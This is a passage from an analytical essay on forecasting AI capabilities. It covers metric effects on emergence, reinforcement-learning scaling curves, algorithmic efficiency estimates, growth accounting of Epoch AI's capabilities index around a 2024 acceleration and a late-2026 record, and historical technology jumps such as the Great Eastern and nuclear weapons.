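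Part of the explanation is the arithmetic of scoring. Suppose a task has a 20-token answer, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. Suppose also that errors are independent and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of an error on each token.

| Compute | Accuracy on each token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
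| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

Someone who scored only whole answers would see almost no correct ones from the first two models and then a sudden rise, although the effect of compute on the model had not changed.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities were largely a mirage created by the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones produce smooth and predictable changes. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the metric didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

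Later experiments partly support both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and by another continuous measure, instead of by accuracy. Performance still turned upwards once training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into separate clusters of successes and failures, even under a continuous measure of error.

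A model's loss could plausibly fall smoothly even if the model learns many small skills abruptly, because the skills may arrive at different moments and look smooth on average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses this idea and finds that skills appear at random steps in training. It also finds that altering a few of the model's internal components can bring out a skill early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

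*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. Forecasts that use more detailed data can do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network on records of open models' training runs, using the full distribution of token losses instead of only the average, and predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2%.

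One of Wei and colleagues' examples shows how people could misidentify the cause of a jump. GPT-3, given a single example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM then scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute. If Google had also changed the architecture, people would probably have attributed the improvement to the new design.

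### Reinforcement learning follows a less certain curve

The formulas so far describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but developers also use compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring what this kind of compute buys. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

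R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve climbs. As an invented example, let R₀ be 25%, A 61%, B 1 and C_mid 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 32.2% | |
| 2,500 | 37.0% | 4.8 points |
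| 5,000 | 43.0% | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 49.0% | 6.0 points |
| 20,000 | 53.8% | 4.8 points |
| 40,000 | 57.0% | 3.2 points |
| 80,000 | 58.9% | 1.9 points |

On such a curve, the capability gained from each doubling of an input rises and then falls, even though the relationship between input and capability stays the same. A developer whose models were entering the steep part would see progress speed up, but a forecast that extended that pace would be too high a few doublings later.

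For their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. They extrapolated by only a factor of two, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated GPT-4's loss by a factor of thousands. They tested the model on held-out maths problems from the same collection as its training problems. Results on a separate maths competition also improved, but they left open how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

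The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, well above the two-point difference between repeat runs. Other choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with more, so it is risky to judge an algorithm from a short test. A much larger pre-trained model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

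An S-curve may not be the right shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a line that rises by the same amount for every doubling of compute. Both fitted the measured results almost perfectly, because most training runs stop long before they reach a plateau. Predictions were accurate up to about twice the measured compute in maths but varied more in coding and planning. The two curves' predictions differ most for very large increases in compute, which is the case an observer of a jump has to judge.

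Forecasts have extended further with a different measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the average reward of reinforcement-learning agents did not rise smoothly with compute, but their Elo rating, a relative score of the kind used for chess players, rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and allowed reliable predictions over two orders of magnitude. It's unclear whether this would work for a language model's reasoning.

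Most of these studies also start from a fixed pre-trained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that research on pre-training usually ignores what happens afterwards, while research on reinforcement learning takes the starting model as given. Its experiments train chess models through both stages, partly to study how to divide compute between them. Larger starting models may also need fewer training examples. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes a study of models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in which the larger ones learned more from each example. An analyst who adds up separate gains from pre-training and reinforcement learning will miss this effect.

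### Which algorithms save compute

Researchers can measure an algorithm's value with an ablation, which means removing it from a model and seeing how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used ablations to try to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but combining all the changes in one model gave only 7.9, so their effects partly overlapped.

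They then compared Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas removing several newer components from a Transformer raised the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale they tested.

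If these lines are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers is worth a factor of 352. Better balance between parameters and data, as in Chinchilla, contributes another factor of 3.7, and the changes that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The researchers set out to explain a factor of 22,000, which is 6.5 times larger. By this estimate, the first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms.

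The extrapolation is very long. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either line would greatly change the result at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. They did no experiments on data. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the makers of one newer dataset claim a factor of ten.

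The historical record seems to show the opposite. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000 estimate, also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β improve over time, and found that these changes contributed little. This is real evidence against large scale-dependent gains, but it is not decisive, because later models in the record nearly always have more compute. That makes it hard to distinguish an algorithm that helps more at larger scale from a steady supply of new algorithms. One critic cited by Gundlach and colleagues thinks that correcting for this overlap could cut the estimate about tenfold. The experiments separate the two effects cleanly, but only in tiny models.

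If the MIT group is right, some of the progress that seems to come from new methods actually comes from older ones that help more as compute grows. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design. The researchers illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the model for each token. The series' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. An estimate of how fast algorithms are improving should therefore name the algorithm used for comparison.

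### What the step to reasoning models was worth

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, far outscored its likely predecessor GPT-4o in maths and science, though it used little extra training compute. In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a quantity they call the compute-equivalent gain.

They first fitted an S-curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, the central estimate was about 10, with results from 1 to 100.

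This number also includes the effect of compute used for answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and turning it on multiplied its output length by 10 to 20. Because both modes use the same underlying model, comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the study. The comparison suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain would mean a factor of roughly three each.

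Ho and Berg acknowledge other weaknesses. They had few data points, some models may have seen the test questions in training, and outsiders can only guess which older model each reasoning model was built from. Their curve also ignores other algorithmic improvements among the older models, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken barely rose.

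The estimate comes from o1's scores, so it is more useful for judging later models than for explaining o1. If reasoning training improves maths scores about as much as ten times the compute would, but barely improves scores on some other tasks, then gains that follow the same pattern in a new model probably come from the same method.

### When several inputs change at once

Most of these experiments are small and public, and they change one thing at a time. A laboratory preparing a new flagship model may change its size, data, reinforcement learning and architecture together, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. For example, Khatri and colleagues found that the precision fix raised the ceiling by nine points in an early version of their method, but made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model once they had improved the rest of the method.

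When an algorithm helps more at larger scale, there is no single answer to how much of a gain came from compute. In the earlier example, the new method adds 6 points for every doubling of compute and the old one adds 3. If a laboratory goes from the old method with 8 units of compute to the new one with 128, its score rises from 109 to 142, a gain of 33 points.

| Which change to count first | Points from compute | Points from the method |
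|---|---|---|
| Compute | 12 | 21 |
| Method | 24 | 9 |

Compute accounts for 36% of the gain in the first row and 73% in the second, although both rows use the same four scores. If the new method had added 9 points at every scale, compute would account for 12 points in either order. An analyst can average the two rows, but that average is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

The old method would have scored 121 with the new compute, so increasing compute without changing the method explains 12 of the 33 points. The laboratory could check this by training a second model with the old method, but at full scale that would cost as much as the first.

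## What public score records show when inputs are counted

Outsiders can't train a second flagship model to find out what the old method would have scored, so they have to work from public benchmark scores and whatever they know about each model's inputs. The clearest change in those scores came in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the record score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. It also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

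### The acceleration of 2024

Here are some of the models that held the ECI record, with the scores and intervals Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7 to 129.5 |
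| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | set at 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The record rose by 17 points in the fifteen months before GPT-4 and by less than 2 points in the thirteen months after it, so the slope of 8 points a year averages a fast stretch and a slow one. The uncertainty intervals on the early scores are also very wide, and Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023. The later slope of 15 points a year is much better established than the earlier slope of 8.

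Ho and colleagues found the same bend with their own version of the index. They fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores and estimated the meeting point from the data. The lines met in April 2024, and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just under their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated scores with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if such a method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a probability of 10% to 23%.

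An accelerating curve is more convincing if it also predicts later scores better than a straight line does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves this way.

| Curve | How scores rise |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | At one constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Along two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | At a constant rate that may change once |
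| Log-augmented, quadratic, power law, exponential | At a rate that keeps increasing, in four different ways |
| Hyperbolic | At a rate that grows without limit as a certain date approaches |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted later scores, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, so overfitting does not improve a more flexible curve's rank.

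The test covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve machine-learning problems. Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. These included keeping only record-setting models and keeping only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another way was to interpolate scores for the days between records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

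The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't establish whether progress has settled at a higher rate or is still speeding up.

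WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

### A known cause can come with a lasting change

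In December 2024, an observer could have attributed o1's high score to OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. But a forecast that treated this as a single step up, followed by progress at the old 8 points a year, would have been too low. Starting from o1's 142.3, a line with that slope reaches 149.6 by November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 that month, and even the bottom of its interval is 151.5.

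The observer would have been wrong about the trend despite identifying the cause correctly. Reasoning training was more than a one-time improvement, because developers could keep adding compute to both the training and the answers. We can't infer from one case how often a new algorithm brings a steeper trend, but this case shows that someone can explain a jump correctly and still have no grounds for expecting the old trend to continue.

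The bend comes in April 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared in September, partly because some of the early rise had other sources. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't a reasoning model, scored 132.3 in May 2024, five points above GPT-4 Turbo. A fit made of two joined lines can also date a change too early, because it can't represent a jump. For example, if scores jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then rose by 15 points a year instead of 8, the old and new lines would meet 3/7 of a year earlier, in April, because the gap between them shrinks by 7 points for each year we go back.

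"Reasoning" is also a loose name for the cause. Epoch AI points out that several changes arrived within a few months of each other: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more compute to answer. Some of these are new methods and others are larger inputs, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Do the measures share a bias?

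Three measures that accelerate together are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. That could be because both measures track general ability, or because both depend on the same narrower skills.

The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all rely heavily on maths and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. If developers started training much harder on such tasks in 2024, all three measures would accelerate even if models kept improving at the old rate in everything else. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models.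 The straight line on WeirdML is roughly what we would expect if the acceleration came from this targeted training.

Some kinds of error can't explain the agreement. For example, the assumed S-curve could stretch the top of the ECI scale, but it wouldn't affect the time horizon, which METR measures in human working time. The two accelerations also differ in date and size, which is mild evidence against a single shared artefact, though neither date is very certain.

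Better maths and programming is also a real gain in capability. The objection is much stronger against the claim that AI in general began to improve twice as fast than against the same claim about these two fields. Benchmarks that cover several years of models in other fields would help settle the matter, and Epoch AI says it would like to add some.

### Growth accounting

To find out how much of the acceleration came from larger inputs, we can borrow a method from economics. Growth accounting splits the growth of a country's output into contributions from capital and labour, plus a residual:

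growth of output = a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour + residual

Here a is capital's share of national income. Suppose a is 0.4 and output grows by 8% a year, capital by 12% and labour by 3%. Capital then contributes 4.8 percentage points of the growth and labour 1.8, which leaves a residual of 1.4 percentage points. Economists often attribute the residual to better technology, but it also includes any error in measuring the inputs.

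A well-known dispute about East Asia centered on such a mistake. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Alwyn Young (1995) attributed most of the region's rapid growth to investment, schooling and a larger workforce. For Singapore, these inputs left only about 0.2 percentage points of annual growth unexplained between 1966 and 1990. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, Paul Krugman (1994) drew on Young's earlier work and argued that such growth had to slow down. For instance, Singapore had nearly doubled the share of its people in work and couldn't do so again.

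Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) challenged the figures for Singapore in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* If Singapore had accumulated as much capital as its national accounts showed, the return on capital should have fallen, but it had stayed roughly constant. Hsieh calculated the residual from wages and returns instead of quantities and got a figure more than two percentage points a year higher. The two methods gave similar results for South Korea and Hong Kong.

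The same accounting works for AI scores:

points a year = points per tenfold of compute × tenfolds of compute a year + residual

Globaia, which redraws Epoch AI's data, reports that training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. It also gives a doubling time of nine months, which would mean growth of only 2.5 times a year, but its total of more than 10,000-fold growth since 2020 fits the fivefold rate much better.

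To estimate how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, we need models that differ in compute but use the same methods. Meta's Llama families come close, because Meta trained the models in each family on the same data with the same recipe, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In Epoch AI's table, the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters score 94.5 and 113.6, a gain of 19 points for ten times the compute. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters score 115.5 and 127.7, a gain of 12 points for fifty times the compute, or about 7 points per tenfold increase.

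The next table applies both values, and one in between, to the slopes before and after April 2024, assuming compute grew fivefold a year throughout.

| Points per tenfold of compute | Points a year from compute | Residual before | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 19 | 13.3 | −5.3 | 1.7 |

The last row is implausible for the earlier period, since it would mean that methods were getting worse. Each tenfold increase in compute probably added fewer than 19 points at the frontier, or compute grew more slowly than assumed. But the residual rises by 7 points a year in every row, so steady growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration, whatever the gain per tenfold. At 10 points per tenfold, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 25-fold a year, and Globaia's figures show no increase close to that.

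Better algorithms don't necessarily account for all 7 points, because the residual also includes any growth in inputs that are hard to measure, as capital was in Singapore. These inputs include data and the compute models use to answer questions, which grew a great deal when reasoning models arrived.

### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate the gain in efficiency. They first measured k, the capability gained from a given multiplication of compute, within three Llama families of four models each. They then used k to remove the effect of compute from the scores of the best models and measured how fast b, the quality of the methods, rose over time. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year on their scale, which gives:

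efficiency gain = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The results for the three families are far apart.

| Family used to measure k | k | Rise in b a year | Efficiency gain a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

An error in k affects the answer twice. If k is too low, compute gets too little credit for past progress, so the rise in b comes out too large. Dividing by the low k then makes each unit of b look equivalent to more compute than it is. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result and can't explain it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

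The estimate also depends on which models Ho and colleagues follow over time. The sixfold estimate uses the most capable models at each date. When they instead followed the models with the highest b, those that did best for their compute, the central estimate rose to about 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40. For comparison, the older estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years works out to about 2.7 times a year.

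### From points to compute

With an estimate of efficiency, we can convert ECI points into effective compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, close to the older estimate. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, which is 1.18 tenfolds. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, each tenfold of effective compute is worth:

15 / log₁₀(5 × 3) = 12.8 points

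If efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and each tenfold increase corresponds to 10.2 points. The table also includes both ends of the range that Ho and colleagues give, and shows how much extra effective compute a model would need to score 5 points above the trend.

| Efficiency gain a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Points per tenfold | Extra effective compute for 5 points |
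|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 time) | 5 times | 21.5 | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 15 times | 12.8 | 2.5 times |
| 6 times | 30 times | 10.2 | 3.1 times |
| 50 times | 250 times | 6.3 | 6.3 times |

The two middle rows give fairly similar estimates for a jump of this size. A developer that used about three times the usual compute for the date, with the usual methods, could expect to score roughly 5 points above the calendar trend. Across the full range of estimates, such a score could take anywhere from less than twice the usual compute to more than six times.

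One problem with the conversion is that the sixfold figure depends on the scores, because Ho and colleagues calculated it from benchmark results and the Llama value of k. The row for six times therefore mostly reproduces that value of k on a different scale.

The conversion also assumes a steady relation between effective compute and scores, even though the slope nearly doubled over the period. With the slope of 8 from before April 2024, the same fivefold and threefold growth gives only 6.8 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. An analyst who uses 12.8 for recent models has to accept either that each tenfold increase began to add almost twice as many points or that efficiency began to improve faster. Either would be a regime change in what inputs yield, so the conversion can't be used to argue that no such change happened in 2024. It can only help to judge whether a later model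 departs from the trend since then.

### Why time stands in for compute

The estimates differ so much because developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time. Suppose compute grew exactly fivefold every year and scores rose by 15 points a year. That record would fit perfectly whether the whole rise came from compute, at 21.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, from better methods, or from any mixture of the two.

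Only models that used an unusual amount of compute for their date can separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. A small new model shows what newer methods can do with little compute, and a very large one shows what compute adds to the methods of its time. The Llama families are useful for this reason. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, whose scores also depend on the compute used to train the teacher model.

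The leading closed models set most of the recent records, and their developers usually keep training compute secret. If an analyst estimates the missing figures by assuming that compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the estimates depend only on release date, so any model above the calendar trend will also be above the estimated input trend. If a developer used three times the usual compute, the analyst would credit the resulting 5 extra points to better algorithms.

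The Llama results may not apply to closed models. They show how much scores improved with compute under Meta's methods, at the scale of those models. With Anthropic's or OpenAI's methods in 2026, scores may improve more or less for each tenfold increase in compute. To find out, an outsider would need to know how much compute was used to train at least two models built with the same methods.

### The record of November 2026

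Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data gives it a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a new record. Hong (2026) confirms in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on Epoch AI's site, that these two models top the index.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the previous model to draw attention, led with a score of 166 after its release in September. That score was almost exactly on the trend line, which starts at GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and rises by 15 points a year, reaching 166 in early September 2026. By 9 November the line reaches 169, so Fable 5.2 is about 5 points above it, or four months ahead.

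Some of that gap may come from comparing different editions of the index. Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch AI's December 2025 table had it at 125.8. If the current edition put GPT-6 Astra at 169, Fable 5.2 would lead it by 5 points instead of 8. Scores for recent models also have uncertainty intervals of several points, so a 5-point gap is notable but could be partly noise.

Fable 5.2 is only one model, and its score isn't enough to tell whether it is a one-off burst, a lasting step up or part of a steeper trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored well above the trend on the AECI, and METR has since found faster growth on that index from October 2025.

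The available details about Fable 5.2's inputs mostly concern how it answers. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model also came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different collection of benchmarks. There, it produced 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

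Fable 5.2 used far more tokens than the median, which could explain part of its ECI score if Epoch AI's results came from similar settings. But it should be compared with earlier record holders, which may also have used far more tokens than the median. If GPT-6 Astra wrote answers of similar length, the extra tokens can't explain why Fable 5.2 scored higher.

Less public information is available about training. Anthropic publishes a system card for each model, which describes its tests and risks and summarizes its training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi finds no meaningful difference between the training summary in the new model's card and those in earlier cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less per token. Larger models are usually slower and more expensive to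 run, so this is weak evidence against a big increase in size. It is little help in estimating training compute, because a developer can train a model of the same size for longer, use more reinforcement learning or distil it from a larger model.

Under the two middle conversions, an extra 5 points would take about 2.5 to 3 times the effective compute expected for the date. Anthropic could have reached that with a larger training run, better methods or both, and the public figures for Fable 5.2 are consistent with all three explanations.

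## Earlier jumps with known causes and what followed them

We can't tell from the public figures for Fable 5.2 whether it is a one-off or the start of a faster trend, but we might learn from history how often jumps have led to faster trends. The largest collection of cases comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked for abrupt progress in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

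### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden turns. They then looked for historical data, but did not examine or did not finish examining about fifty of the suggestions.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years and called it large if it was worth at least a hundred. They also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend.

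AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, lists 88 jumps that each exceeded ten years' progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and clear departures from the earlier trend. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Because the researchers searched specifically for abrupt progress, they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common it is.

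These jumps are far bigger than the ones people argue about in AI. Fable 5.2 was about four months ahead of the calendar trend, a thirtieth of the smallest jump AI Impacts counted. The group found no ten-year jump in either of the two AI trends it studied. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. The size of a jump is a poor guide to what follows it. AlexNet, a neural network in the 2012 ImageNet picture-labelling contest, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, but its success helped start the era of deep learning.

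### Do jumps bring faster growth?

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump.

| Record | Jump | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest artificial light | About 1,000 years (argon flashes, 1943) | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |
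| Aircraft speed | 19 years (Fairey Delta 2, 1956) | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Warmest superconductor | 140 years (YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987) | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year |

Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The chance depends on whether we count trends or jumps. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump, and in 14 of them, or 70%, a jump coincided with a change in growth. Those twenty trends had 88 jumps in total, so if only one jump in each of the 14 trends came with a new growth rate, the share is 14 out of 88, or 16%.

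The method also makes some of these coincidences inevitable. Suppose a record that has risen by 2 units a year starts to rise by 20, with no sudden step. If the next data point comes ten years later, it will be 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would count that as a 90-year jump, although only the slope changed. The researchers usually recognised a faster trend only at its third point, so the first two points on a steeper line could each count as a jump.

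Faster growth can also last for several records and then stop. The height of the tallest structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. Over about the next hundred years, four more pyramids set records, the last at 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### A giant ship and a new kind of bomb

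Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Great Eastern, an iron steamship 211 metres long, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares its tonnage with the record for British warships and finds a jump equal to 416 years of progress at the earlier rate.

That number is based on exponential growth in ship sizes, but they had been growing faster than that, and a hyperbola fits them well. The Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. But the same curve predicts ships of unlimited size by about 1869, so it must have stopped fitting soon afterwards.

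The Great Eastern was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables. Other builders didn't match its size for decades. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the City of Paris, a liner completed in 1889, at 10,499 gross tons, compared with 18,915 for the Great Eastern. The first longer ship appeared in 1899, and the first with a higher gross tonnage in 1901.

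Still, ships grew faster after the Great Eastern than the old trend predicted. At the rate behind the 416-year estimate, a second ship of that size should have arrived in the twenty-third century, but it took 43 years. Iron is probably one reason. HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, had nearly 50% more tonnage than the record wooden warship of the year before, and bigger warships followed. The Great Eastern combined a lasting improvement, the iron hull, with a decision to build far bigger than the market needed. Other shipbuilders adopted iron hulls, but for forty years they avoided building so far beyond demand.

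Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power that had a different kind of cause. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and attributes it to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, but no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have had the same result.

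The jump from nuclear weapons doesn't appear on every measure. By rough estimates in 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development costs, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. On this evidence, nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

The trend after 1945 was far steeper than the one before it. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein 2013) compares the explosive yield of American nuclear weapons with their weight. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, yielded 0.004 kilotons per kilogram, and the most efficient later weapons came close to 6, about 1,500 times as much. Much of that improvement came from fusion, a second new mechanism. Progress then levelled off, and the weapon designer Theodore Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best designs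 had probably come close to the practical limit.

Few people could have predicted the jump in explosive power, since even physicists generally didn't think nuclear weapons were possible a few years before the first ones, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* But once physicists understood the cause, they could estimate how much further explosive power might increase. Only about 1.3% of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb underwent fission, so better designs could clearly improve on it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much capability a new AI training method can eventually yield.

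### AlphaGo

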